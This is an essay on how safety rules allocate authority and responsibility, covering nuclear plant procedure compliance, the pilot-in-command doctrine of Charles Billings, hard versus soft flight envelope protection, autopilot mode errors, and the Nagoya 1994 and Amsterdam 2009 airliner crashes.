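The historical case for strict rules is strong. In the introduction to Le Coze and Journé's essay collection *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), Jean-Christophe Le Coze recalls an 1842 train crash at Meudon, France. Fire killed 55 passengers, many of whom could not escape because the carriage doors were locked. Railways then stopped locking them. Good procedures pass on the lessons of such accidents to people who never saw them. Le Coze finds it difficult to imagine nuclear power or civil aviation reaching their present safety without procedures and compliance with them.

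People who deviate can also be wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #101* describes a shift supervisor who opened a valve when the reactor's power level was above the limit in the procedures. Two operators reminded him of the rule. He insisted that the valve was not open because its "open" light was off, but the valve could be up to 4% open without turning on that light. The plant's owner fired him and the shift manager.

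A rule can also give authority to people who would otherwise have little. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, studied Diablo Canyon, a well-run plant in California. Radiation-protection staff there could, and were supposed to, halt refuelling if they saw a dangerous practice, even though each reactor earned about $100,000 an hour when running. Without the rule, they would have had to win an argument with people under pressure to finish. The Online Ethics Center's *Rick Parks* describes such an argument during the clean-up at Three Mile Island, where managers resisted engineers who wanted to test a crane before using it. The clean-up operation tended to bypass its own procedures.

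*Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) provides the best evidence that strict compliance need not create a bind. Both plants required verbatim compliance, and everyone knew that the procedures were incomplete. The sociological theory Bourrier used predicted that workers would bend the rules informally, much as the workers Hirschhorn studied did. Instead they complied, because they could get a procedure changed quickly.

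The two plants did this in different ways. At the first, workers and foremen had no authority to change a procedure, but engineers with that authority worked in the foremen's offices during shutdowns, and there were as many of them as foremen. At the second plant, the foreman wrote the change with the crew. If it affected equipment important for safety, a committee of senior managers had to approve it first. The committee met every morning and could meet at other times if necessary. A mechanic there explained that failing to follow a procedure meant "big trouble", so "most of the time we need to change it".

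Workers have a much stronger reason to deviate quietly from procedures when changes take a long time to approve, because delays are expensive. Suppose ten procedures turn out not to fit during a shutdown, and each one holds up the whole schedule until somebody approves a change. If each approval takes four hours, the plant loses 40 hours, or $4 million at Diablo Canyon's rate. If each takes 15 minutes, the plant loses two and a half hours, or $250,000.

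Bourrier's findings suggest that verbatim compliance trapped Hirschhorn's workers largely because they could not get a bad procedure changed in time. The findings also qualify the rule that whoever answers for an outcome must have matching authority. Workers at the first plant lacked that authority, but they could reach someone who had it and did not resent depending on that person. This remedy is expensive, though. Bourrier also observed maintenance during planned shutdowns, when a crew can usually stop and ask, while a control-room crew in an emergency may not have time to do so.

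### Making people answer for more than they control

Some management theorists object to matching authority and responsibility at all. Accountants' version of Urwick's rule is the controllability principle, which holds that managers should answer only for what they control. Simons (2010), in *Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation*, used 102 field studies to compare managers' span of control, the resources they command, with their span of accountability, the range of results on which superiors judge them. Accountability was wider in most cases, and in 70% of the organisations according to *Broader Reach, More Innovation*, a summary of the research in strategy+business.

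Simons calls the difference the "entrepreneurial gap" and proposes that senior managers use it to encourage innovation. People who cannot meet their targets with their own resources have to persuade colleagues to help or find a new way of working. *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change* (Simons and Dávila, 2021) follows the German company Henkel from 2008 to 2013 and reports that its senior managers deliberately created such a gap to stimulate individual initiative.

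A mechanic at Bourrier's second plant said that foremen seemed to be responsible for everything, so the crew tried to help theirs "cover all the ground". If people doing hazardous work answered only for the tasks they fully controlled, they would have less reason to notice a colleague's problem.

Still, the argument does not justify the arrangement at Hirschhorn's plant. Simons found that accountability and control were closely aligned in activities that exploit what an organisation already does, though few tasks and functions fell into this group. Running a reactor by established procedures is more like these activities than like developing a new business. When one technology start-up in the research wanted tighter control of its operations, its executives narrowed managers' areas of responsibility.

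An entrepreneurial gap also works only if people are allowed to choose their methods. strategy+business reports that when an investment bank made its group heads answerable for profitability, it also let them decide how to distribute resources and when to cut costs. The plant workers Hirschhorn described had wide accountability but no such freedom. They showed plenty of initiative anyway, but had to hide it. Failed experiments also do more harm at a reactor than at a bank, and the harm may fall on people outside the plant.

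The gap has drawbacks even in ordinary companies. Elided Branches (2015), a management blog, warns that without shared priorities, resources usually go to the best political players rather than the best ideas. Simons's survey mainly shows that gaps are common, which doesn't establish that they improve results.

The argument may apply better to the blunt end of a nuclear plant. Engineers who had to answer for how well their procedures worked in the field, not just for writing them, would have a reason to ask the mechanics. Diablo Canyon encouraged this kind of initiative. La Porte and Thomas found more groups there searching for errors and improving procedures than the NRC required. One radiation-protection manager greeted NRC inspectors with a list of his four or five most serious problems and asked them to check his solutions.

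### Compliance and initiative in recent research

Few safety researchers now treat rules and judgement as alternatives. In Le Coze and Journé's collection, Le Coze argues that the balance between them depends on the industry and on what an organisation spends on training, engineering and support, so nobody can settle it by looking at front-line workers alone.

In the same book, the psychologist Gudela Grote proposes matching the type of rule to the uncertainty of the situation. Action rules state exactly what to do, process rules guide people in deciding what to do, and goal rules set priorities. At Crystal River, the instruction to keep the pressure at the maximum was an action rule. A process rule might have told operators who doubted the limit whom to call and how to keep the tank safe in the meantime. In his own chapter, Woods recommends "guided adaptability", in which organisations make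 plans but expect the people doing the work to revise them.

More flexible rules give workers back some authority but can also make their actions harder to defend. After an accident, an operator who followed a precise instruction can point to it, but if the rule set only a goal, the operator has to defend a judgement. *Two types of bureaucracy* (1996) describes how formal rules in organisations can stifle people but can also guide them and relieve the stress of not knowing what others expect.

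Meanwhile, the number of rules has grown. Le Coze attributes this to management standards that outside auditors check, regulators who ask companies to write their own internal rules, and outsourcing, which turns working relationships into contracts. He writes that it has therefore become easier to find a broken rule after an accident. In the same book, the criminologist Paul Almond describes middle managers who get difficult jobs done for their organisation and then lose its support when a breach is discovered.

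## Billings's rule that the pilot must be in command

In an emergency that needs immediate action, an American airline captain may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, a freedom that the workers in Hirschhorn's nuclear plant lacked. The captain has to report the deviation in writing only if the regulator asks. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, grants this permission and makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it.

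Charles Billings, an aerospace medicine specialist at NASA, turned this pairing into a doctrine for designing cockpits. He wrote *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) for the people who design, buy and fly automated airliners. The American airlines' trade association had complained in 1989 that the industry lacked a scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Accident rates were steady or falling, but Billings was troubled by a new class of accident, in which the automation failed without the crew noticing, or worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

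### The chain of reasoning

Billings assumed that the human operator would continue to bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight. He derived his other requirements from that assumption:

1. The pilot bears the ultimate responsibility for safety.
2. The pilot must therefore be in command.
3. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved, either by flying the aircraft or by managing the people and machines that fly it.
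4. To be involved, the pilot must be informed, through a continuous flow of information about the state and progress of the flight.
5. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail, and digital computers tend to fail in unpredicted ways.
6. The automation must be predictable, because a pilot recognises a failure by comparing what the machine does with a mental model of what it normally does.
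7. The automation must also monitor the pilot, because people fail unpredictably too.
8. Pilot and automation must each know what the other intends, because neither can check the other's actions without knowing their purpose.

Most of this chain is meant to keep pilots from losing effective authority, as Bainbridge saw plant operators do. One of Billings's examples was a China Airlines 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limits, and the crew missed several clearly visible indications of this. The aircraft then rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before they regained control. The captain had full legal authority throughout, but for the first part of the emergency he did not know he needed to use it.

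The law supports Billings's argument less firmly than he suggested. He wrote that federal regulations give the pilot in command "essentially unlimited authority", but section 91.3 lets the pilot deviate from only one part of the rules, and only in an emergency. A rule for airlines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), gives the captain authority "without limitation", but over other crew members and their duties. Neither rule mentions flight computers. While section 91.3 was in force, American regulators certified the Airbus A320, whose computers refuse some of the pilot's commands. A manufacturer can therefore comply with the law and still violate Billings's rule.

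### What the rule asks of designers

Billings distinguished two ways of supervising automation that can fly a whole programmed route. In management by exception, the automation carries out the programme unless the pilot objects, while in management by consent it needs the pilot's approval before starting each new phase. He thought management by consent was the more promising way to keep pilots involved, and noted that the A320 already required consent for one step: it would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enabled it.

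He admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep this consent from becoming perfunctory. Any tasks designers added had to matter to the flight, because pilots would resent chores invented to check that they were awake and would find ways round them. One airline had suggested giving long-haul crews the tools to keep replanning their route for economy.

Billings also wanted automation to be subordinate. It should take command only in situations its designers had defined beforehand, and the pilot should be able to countermand it easily. He called some engine controllers potentially insubordinate because they cut an engine to idle when they detected that it was turning too fast, even if no other engine was running. Pilots could not lock out this feature.

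But he did not want machines to carry out every command without question. Twice, pilots of twin-engine airliners had shut off the fuel to both engines soon after take-off, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls. Billings suggested that the automation ask for confirmation before such an act. He also thought it should prevent pilots from selecting a potentially unsafe automatic mode or warn them of the danger.

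His guideline on operating limits also has an exception. Designers should not, "without truly compelling reasons", stop pilots from exceeding the normal limits when safety requires it. The rule therefore strongly favours the pilot, but a designer with such reasons can depart from it.

### How the wording changed

In 1994 Woods and colleagues quoted Billings as writing in 1991 that if people are to remain responsible for safe operation, "they must retain effective authority". In the closest passage in the NASA report's discussion of command, Billings wrote that pilots and controllers who keep the responsibility must keep "the authority to command those operations", without using the word "effective". The quoted sentence may come from a journal article on his philosophy that he also published in 1991.

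The two versions differ little in meaning, but Woods and colleagues described the whole sentence as Billings's fundamental premise. In Billings's own argument, the premise is only that the pilot is responsible, and he derives the need for command from it. The distinction matters when judging whether the derivation is sound.

In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996), Billings put more emphasis on teamwork. He linked many incidents and a few serious accidents to automation that was complex, autonomous, tightly coupled and poor at giving feedback, and he called for better communication and cooperation between people and machines. In his 1997 book, *Aviation Automation*, he kept his original definition of human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators" towards stated objectives.

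Billings made his strongest statement of the rule in a 1997 talk to researchers on intelligent systems, where he extended it to people and machines in general. He argued that human operators must have full authority over the machines because they are entirely responsible for the outcomes. He explained that full authority meant having the means to intervene constructively. This is a weaker requirement than "full authority" suggests, since a pilot may be able to intervene constructively even in an aircraft designed to prevent pilots from stalling it. He also warned that a designer could remove an operator's authority with a line or two of code.

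The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, cites Billings for the rule that designers should automate to support users, not simply because the technology is available. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls helping with the book as Billings's research assistant and extends the argument to air traffic controllers.

### Hard limits and soft limits

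The A320, which entered service in 1988, directly challenged the rule. In older airliners, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. In the A320, computers read the position of the pilot's stick and work out how to move the surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire. The computers can therefore block a pilot's command. Airbus used this ability for envelope protection, software that prevents the pilot from exceeding the aircraft's maximum bank or load, or from raising the nose so far that the wings stall.

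The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) contrasts the A320's "hard" limits with the "soft" limits of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 and the Boeing 777. A pilot can exceed the A320's limits only by switching off some of the flight control computers. The pilot can override the limits on the other two aircraft, and on the MD-11 does so by applying extra force to the controls.

The Council also describes a distinction that Nadine Sarter and Woods drew between a machine's autonomy and its authority. A machine has autonomy if it can do a lot after a single instruction, and authority if the operator cannot override it. An autopilot has great autonomy and little authority, because it can fly for hours without help but the pilot can disconnect it. Envelope protection does no planning, and a pilot may go an entire career without noticing it, but a hard limit has authority within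 its narrow field because the captain cannot override it.

Airbus reasoned that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain should be able to pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling or breaking. Boeing reasoned that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so its pilots feel increasing resistance as they approach a limit but can exceed the limit if they think the alternative is worse.

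Designers of fighter aircraft had already debated this. Billings cited a magazine editorial that compared the American F-16, which had hard limits, with the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27, which had soft limits that pilots could exceed, though the aircraft became progressively harder to handle. The MiG's chief test pilot said that soft limits let pilots make full use of their intellect and initiative, but he admitted that an air force might not prefer such limits.

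Billings favoured soft limits for airliners but conceded that the relevant emergencies were too rare to provide much evidence for either side. His examples are weak. In one, a wide-body crew had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. The A320's software allows up to 67 degrees, so an A320 pilot could have made the same turn.

He also pointed to several crews who had exceeded the legal load limits and, in nearly every case, brought back a damaged aircraft. Hard limits would have made those manoeuvres impossible. But the China Airlines 747, which was damaged as its crew pulled out of the dive, shows a problem with this evidence. Envelope protection would have restricted the pull-out, but it might also have prevented the roll that made it necessary.

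A rough calculation shows what is at stake when a pilot has to pull up. Suppose an airliner is descending towards the ground at 20 degrees and 200 metres a second. If *v* is its speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *n* the load on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, it will follow a curve with a radius of about

*v*² / (*g* × (*n* − 1)).

The height the aircraft loses before levelling off is that radius multiplied by (1 − cos 20°). With a hard limit of 2.5 times its weight, it loses about 164 metres. If the pilot could pull 50% harder, to 3.75 times, it would lose only 89 metres, provided that the wings could produce that much lift without breaking off. The soft limit could therefore save 75 metres. But the aircraft drops 68 metres in every second before the pull-up begins, so a pilot who hesitates for just over a second for fear of overloading the wings loses all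 of that saving.

Airbus's design is therefore better for pilots who would hesitate near a limit they could exceed, and Boeing's is better for pilots who would pull at once and need more than the limit allows. The calculation cannot show which kind of emergency is more common, and it assumes the computers have correct information.

### When protection failed and when it saved people

The computers on Qantas Flight 72 acted on false data. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending brief, false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight computers were programmed to ignore such a spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A second spike arrived just as that period ended, and the computers accepted it and pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. The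 captain pulled back on his stick, at first without effect. People who were not strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft pitched down again a few minutes later, and at least 119 people were hurt, 12 seriously.

Billings had warned in 1991 that protective systems can fail while the pilot's responsibilities remain. The Qantas crew could see that they had been in level flight, so they understood the situation correctly while the computers were acting on false readings. But a soft limit would probably not have prevented most of the injuries, because the false command lasted less than two seconds and threw people about before any pilot could have overpowered it. Australian investigators found that this flaw had caused such a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Airbus corrected the software. The accident is better evidence for checking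 sensor data rigorously than for letting pilots override the limits. The need for such checks became more urgent when software on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted on false readings.

In the best-known case on the other side, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways A320 soon after it left New York on 15 January 2009. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. He was flying slowly at the end and pulled the stick fully back just before touchdown. The protection let him do so without a stall, which could have dropped the aircraft into the water.

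But the Hudson landing does not prove that hard limits are better. The software also softened Sullenberger's last commands to raise the nose, and he later argued that he could have touched down more gently without it. He had also helped make the protection available by starting the auxiliary power unit early, which kept the flight computers fully powered.

The clearest rescues come from the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. Billings had expected designers to propose airliner systems that also acted by themselves, and asked whether the industry should permit them. Airliners had carried ground proximity warnings since 1975, and crashes in which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground had declined sharply, but these devices only warned the crew.

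The US Air Force began installing its system in 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If the pilot has not reacted by almost the last moment when a pull-up would still work, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of a steep dive. By the early 2020s it had saved more than ten pilots.

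The tally is convincing for pilots who were unconscious, since they could have done nothing. Some pilots who were awake but disoriented might have recovered without help, though they were close to the ground and had little time. The system is compatible with most of Billings's doctrine, because it takes command only in a situation its designers defined beforehand and a conscious pilot can override it. It conflicts with his rule only if being in command means that a machine may never act without the pilot's consent.

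### Sheridan's doubts about the phrase

By the mid-1990s "human-centred automation" was fashionable. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected in *Human centered automation* (1995) that the term's precise meaning was not widely understood, and asked in the subtitle whether it was an oxymoron or common sense. Like Bainbridge, he doubted that people would do well as monitors and backups for automation.

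Sheridan's 1987 ten-level scale of automation, reprinted by the National Research Council, helps explain the first complaint. At the lowest level, the person does everything, and at the highest, the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At levels in between, the computer may suggest an action and carry it out if the person approves (level five), allow the person a limited time to veto it (level six), or act and then inform the person (level seven). A designer could describe any of these three arrangements as working "cooperatively" with the pilot, so Billings's definition leaves open who should prevail when pilot and machine disagree. His rule about command settles that question, but a designer can use the phrase without following the rule.

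Later evidence supports Sheridan's second doubt. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, cites a 2013 working group that found pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. A pilot who has the authority to overrule a machine but is reluctant to do so provides less protection than the rule assumes.

A defender of Billings could reply that he had anticipated this. He expected pilots to lose touch with the flight without real work and good information, so he asked designers to provide both, and he wanted the machines to monitor the pilots as well. If pilots monitor badly in cockpits that don't meet these requirements, the cockpit design may be at fault. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes designers can keep pilots involved during long, uneventful flights, and Billings himself thought this would not be easy.

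The better argument for the rule is that a person, even one who is a mediocre monitor on an ordinary day, may be the only part of the system that can improvise when something fails in a way nobody planned for. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled the hydraulics that moved the control surfaces. The crew steered with the throttles of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived. Billings cited the accident as a reason to keep people in a central position.

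### Whether responsibility requires full authority

Billings's central argument is that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for safety. This argument needs Urwick's rule that authority should match responsibility, but even with that rule the conclusion does not follow. If a captain answers for something that a computer controls, an airline or a legislature can remove the mismatch by giving the captain control or by holding someone else accountable. Billings considered only the first remedy because he assumed from the beginning that responsibility would stay with the pilot.

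Billings wrote that hard limits put designers, rather than pilots, "in the position of ultimate command". Under Fayol's rule, the manufacturer would then be accountable for the limits and the data behind them, and the captain for decisions made within them. This division seems fair for Flight 72, where the captain had no way to prevent the first dive.

Moving responsibility to the designers of a limit creates other problems. They are not on the aircraft, and there may be hundreds of them, so it can be hard to hold any of them to account. Pilots who no longer answered for staying inside the limits might watch them less closely. Billings already feared that pilots who believed the software protected them would become less mindful of safe limits. Unless the law changes along with the design, the captain remains "directly responsible" for the whole operation of the aircraft, including what the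 computers will not let the captain do. As long as that is so, Billings's complaint about hard limits is justified on grounds of fairness, even if the limits save lives.

The inference from responsibility to *full* authority is even weaker. Captains need only enough authority to do what they are responsible for. A limit that blocked only manoeuvres that would destroy the aircraft would not stop a captain from keeping passengers safe. Real limits are less exact, because they leave some of the aircraft's strength unused and sometimes depend on faulty sensors. A general rule of full authority does not account for how often a particular limit blocks an action that would have helped, which determines whether that limit creates a double bind.

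Billings's argument from improvisation does not have these problems. It would justify giving pilots broad authority even if the law held the manufacturer responsible for every crash. It also accounts for the exceptions better than the argument from responsibility, because it applies only while the pilot can judge the situation better than the machine can. The student who passed out over Arizona was still responsible for his F-16, but he could not improvise.

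## Autopilot mode changes that no pilot commanded

Billings wanted pilots to be able to predict what their automation would do. In the late 1980s, the aviation researcher Earl Wiener found that many pilots of the new computerised airliners could not. They most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that and what it would do next.

Much of the confusion concerned modes, the settings that determine how a machine responds to an instruction and which target it works towards. An autopilot may hold a chosen rate of descent in one mode and a chosen angle of descent in another. Rudisill, in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, describes an A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The display showed 3.3. An angle of 3.3 degrees would have meant descending at about 1,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot was in the rate-of-descent mode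 and took the aircraft down at 3,300 feet a minute.

A mode error occurs when someone gives an instruction that suits one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats it as a joint breakdown, because it requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently depending on the mode.

### How a mode changes

A mode can change in several ways, and the pilot directly commands only some of them:

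- **Pilot input.** The pilot presses the button for a mode, or does something else that changes the mode as a side effect.
- **A reached target.** An autopilot that has climbed to the selected altitude switches from climbing to holding. To climb further, the pilot must set a new altitude and engage a climb mode again.
- **A protection limit.** On the Boeing 737-300 a pilot could select a fixed rate of climb. If the climb was so steep that the speed left its target range, the autopilot dropped the selected rate and switched to a mode that protected the speed.
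- **A sensor value.** An autothrottle, which controls engine power, closes the throttles for touchdown when a radio altimeter reports that the aircraft is a few feet above the ground.

An A320 crash at Bangalore, India, in 1990 shows how a side effect can mislead a pilot. In the A320's "open descent" mode, the engines go to idle and the aircraft descends as steeply as it must to keep its speed. One of at least three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, infer that the pilot did not know he was so close to the old altitude and so had no reason to expect a mode change. The crew discovered the change 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

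An unnoticed mode change takes effective authority away from the pilot. Suppose a captain selects a climb of 2,000 feet a minute, but the autopilot switches to protecting the airspeed and climbs at only 800. The captain still answers for the flight path and can take control by pressing a button, but has no reason to press it until someone notices the change. Until then, the aircraft follows a priority that a designer chose. That priority may be the right one, since a slow climb is safer than a stall.

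A pilot who has missed a mode change is not quite in the double bind as Woods and colleagues defined it. The hotel clerk knew that the software was holding the room and felt caught between two bad choices. The pilot does not yet see a need to act, and nobody has forbidden the pilot to act.

### The studies by Sarter and Woods

Nadine Sarter and Woods studied pilots' difficulties with the flight management system, the computer that lets a crew program a route and have the aircraft fly it. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Their ratings were similar to those in Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, in which about 55% of those with more than a year's experience agreed that the automation still surprised them.

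Sarter and Woods also asked pilots to describe actual surprises and received 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, most often the 737's switch to protecting its speed. Pilots reported other problems more often, including data entry, with 54 reports. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced a surprise may have been more likely to reply. The survey therefore shows what kinds of surprise occur but not how often.

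Sarter then watched 10 crews in 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the 737-300. They quickly mastered standard "recipes" for operating the system. But even in the last sessions, many had trouble with unusual situations, and keeping track of uncommanded mode changes was among the most frequent problems.

In the third study, 20 pilots flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with any of the routine tasks. The researchers also planned events and questions to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge.

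| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected, so that it could push the throttles forward again |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three methods, and 14 suggested at least one that would not work |
| Predict the two main autothrottle indications during take-off | 5 expected both |
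| Say when the go-around mode becomes available on landing | 5 knew the height |

One question, about an indirect mode change, was what would happen if the pilots selected too steep a climb. None of the six new pilots answered correctly, and even among the 14 experienced pilots, five did not. One participant said afterwards that they had never realised they did not know this.

These failure rates are probably much higher than those on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose situations that pilots rarely face. In some of the situations, the pilots also only described what they would do. But pilots need the most from their automation in rare situations, and routine flying had given these pilots little chance to discover what they did not know.

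Sarter and Woods argued in a 1995 paper, an early version of which appears in the NASA report, that automation had changed the nature of mode error. On a word processor, a user makes a mode error by doing something, such as typing a command into the text. An aircraft that changes mode by itself can get into trouble while the pilot does nothing, and the pilot's error is then a failure to intervene. Preventing this error requires what they called mode awareness, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

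They later collected reports from A320 pilots and tested A320 crews in a full simulator. These pilots also experienced automation surprises, where the automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), in *Automation surprises*, extended the argument to automation outside the cockpit.

Woods and Sarter came to describe troublesome automation as strong, silent and difficult to direct. Automation is strong if it can control something important without further instructions, as envelope protection can. It is silent if it gives people little sign of what it is doing or about to do, and difficult to direct if they cannot quickly make it do something else. These qualities are worse together than alone. A crew can stop a strong system in time if they see what it is about to do and have a simple way to prevent it, and a silent system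 can do only limited harm if it has little control over the aircraft.

### Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was flying by hand on the approach to Nagoya, Japan. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the last 100 seconds of the flight.

| Local time | What controlled the aircraft | What the crew could see or feel |
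|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | The first officer accidentally triggers the go lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thrust increases. | The display changes to "GO AROUND". The captain notices within about five seconds and tells him to disengage it. |
| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which go into go-around mode. In 18 seconds they move the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, almost to its nose-up limit. The first officer pushes the control wheel to keep descending, which moves only the elevators, the smaller surfaces hinged to it. | "GO AROUND" stays on the display and the wheel resists. Trim wheels between the pilots turn in the dark cockpit, but no alarm sounds. |
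| 20:14:49 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots. The stabiliser stays where they left it. | The nose is still too high. He tells the captain, "I still cannot push it down." |
| 20:14:57 | A protection against stalling increases engine power, which pushes the nose up further. | The first officer reports that the throttles have latched. |
| 20:15:03 | The captain takes over and reduces power. Eight seconds later he gives up the landing and applies full power. | The wheel resists strongly, and the nose keeps rising. |
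| 20:15:45 | The aircraft, which has climbed steeply and stalled, hits the ground. | |

Of the 271 people aboard, 264 died.

The crew knew the name of the mode throughout. The captain pointed it out when it first appeared and warned the first officer about it twice more. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, or not being able to predict what it will do next. The most harmful of these at Nagoya was that the crew didn't understand how the mode behaved.

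The pilots apparently tried to select the landing mode, but that button could not cancel a go-around. They first had to select different vertical and lateral modes. They may also have believed that pushing the wheel would overrule the autopilot. The A300 let pilots help the autopilot by pushing in some phases of an approach, and the captain had previously flown Boeing 747s. But in go-around mode, pushing overrode only the elevators, while the autopilot kept moving the stabiliser the other way. The stabiliser and elevators together had about three times the area of the elevators alone, so the autopilot had more control authority over pitch than the first officer did.

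He could take back formal control by disconnecting the autopilots, and did so almost a minute before the crash. But the aircraft was set to climb, and neither pilot seems to have realised it. The captain moved the stabiliser only intermittently after taking over.

Airbus and British regulators had made this harder to notice. Airbus originally designed the A300-600 to sound an alarm when the stabiliser kept moving, whether a pilot or the autopilot was moving it. British regulators asked Airbus to reduce excessive alarms during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing the alarm for all flight under autopilot. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews of Airbus aircraft had struggled against their autopilots in similar ways and survived.

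In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force while the aircraft was above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the modification but did not make it mandatory. China Airlines decided to modify each flight computer when it next needed repair, and none needed repair in the 10 months before the crash. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have kept the aircraft out of its dangerous condition.

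### Amsterdam, 2009

A faulty sensor caused the mode change on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, without even an accidental command from the pilots. On 25 February 2009, the first officer was flying the Boeing 737-800's approach to Amsterdam under the captain's supervision while a third pilot observed. The first officer had 44 hours on the type, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

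The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes how the autothrottle and the right autopilot came to work against each other. The autothrottle took its height from the left radio altimeter, while the autopilot, which was steering the aircraft, used the right one.

| Stage | What controlled the aircraft | What the crew could see or feel |
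|---|---|---|
| About 1,950 feet | The left altimeter reads −8 feet. The autothrottle enters its landing mode, "retard flare", and reduces the engines to idle. | The false height appears on the captain's display, and "RETARD" appears as the autothrottle mode. The throttles move back. |
| Descent towards the runway | The autopilot follows the approach path. As the aircraft slows, it raises the nose to stay on the path. | At first the aircraft slows down as the crew intend. Then the speed falls below the 144 knots they have selected, and the nose keeps rising. |
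| About 460 feet | The stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, activates. The first officer pushes the throttles forward, but the captain takes over and the push stops. The autothrottle, still connected, pulls them back. | The controls shake. |
| Nine seconds after the warning | The crew have disconnected the autothrottle and now apply full power. | The aircraft has already stalled, with about 350 feet left. |

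Nine people died, including all three pilots.

Air traffic controllers had directed the aircraft onto the approach close to the runway, so it had to join the descent path from above. The autothrottle had reduced power to idle for a reason the crew did not know, but they needed to lose height and speed, so at first they had no cause to investigate. By the time idle power was too low, they were busy with the landing checklist.

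The crew had noticed that the altimeter was faulty, but they could not tell from this what else depended on it. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, written for the Dutch inquiry, Dekker (2009) treated the accident as an automation surprise. He argued that the manuals and training for this type of 737 encouraged pilots to believe, wrongly, that a fault on the left would not matter if the right autopilot was flying and the right-hand instruments were working.

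### Were the crews at fault?

Both accidents can also look like plain failures of airmanship. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes, but does not endorse, a widespread belief that accidents happen when unreliable people undermine systems that otherwise work as designed. It gives accidents involving pilots and automation as an example.

There is good evidence against both crews. Rudisill observes that the pilots at Nagoya should have either let the autopilot climb or disconnected it completely. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that the captain misjudged the situation and took over late, and that the two pilots coordinated badly. The pilots at Amsterdam could have seen that they were flying too slowly without understanding modes. The Dutch Safety Board found that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not properly stabilised. Lacagnina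 (2010) describes their response to the stall warning as uncoordinated and incorrect. The same altimeter fault had occurred on two of the aircraft's previous few flights, both of which landed safely.

Neither crew was helpless. But the criticism of their training is consistent with the view of Sarter and Woods, who blamed both gaps in pilots' knowledge and displays that gave poor feedback. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found similar problems at Nagoya, where the training was insufficient for such complicated automation and the manufacturer's manual was unclear. According to the manual, overriding the autopilot protected pilots against a malfunction, but they were prohibited from overriding an autopilot that was working normally. The manual did not explain how to tell the two situations apart, so pilots who were not taught the difference in training could not learn it there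 either.

The earlier Airbus incidents also make it hard to blame the Nagoya crash on two unusually poor pilots, because other crews had got into the same kind of struggle. Those crews survived, so the design made an accident more likely but not inevitable.

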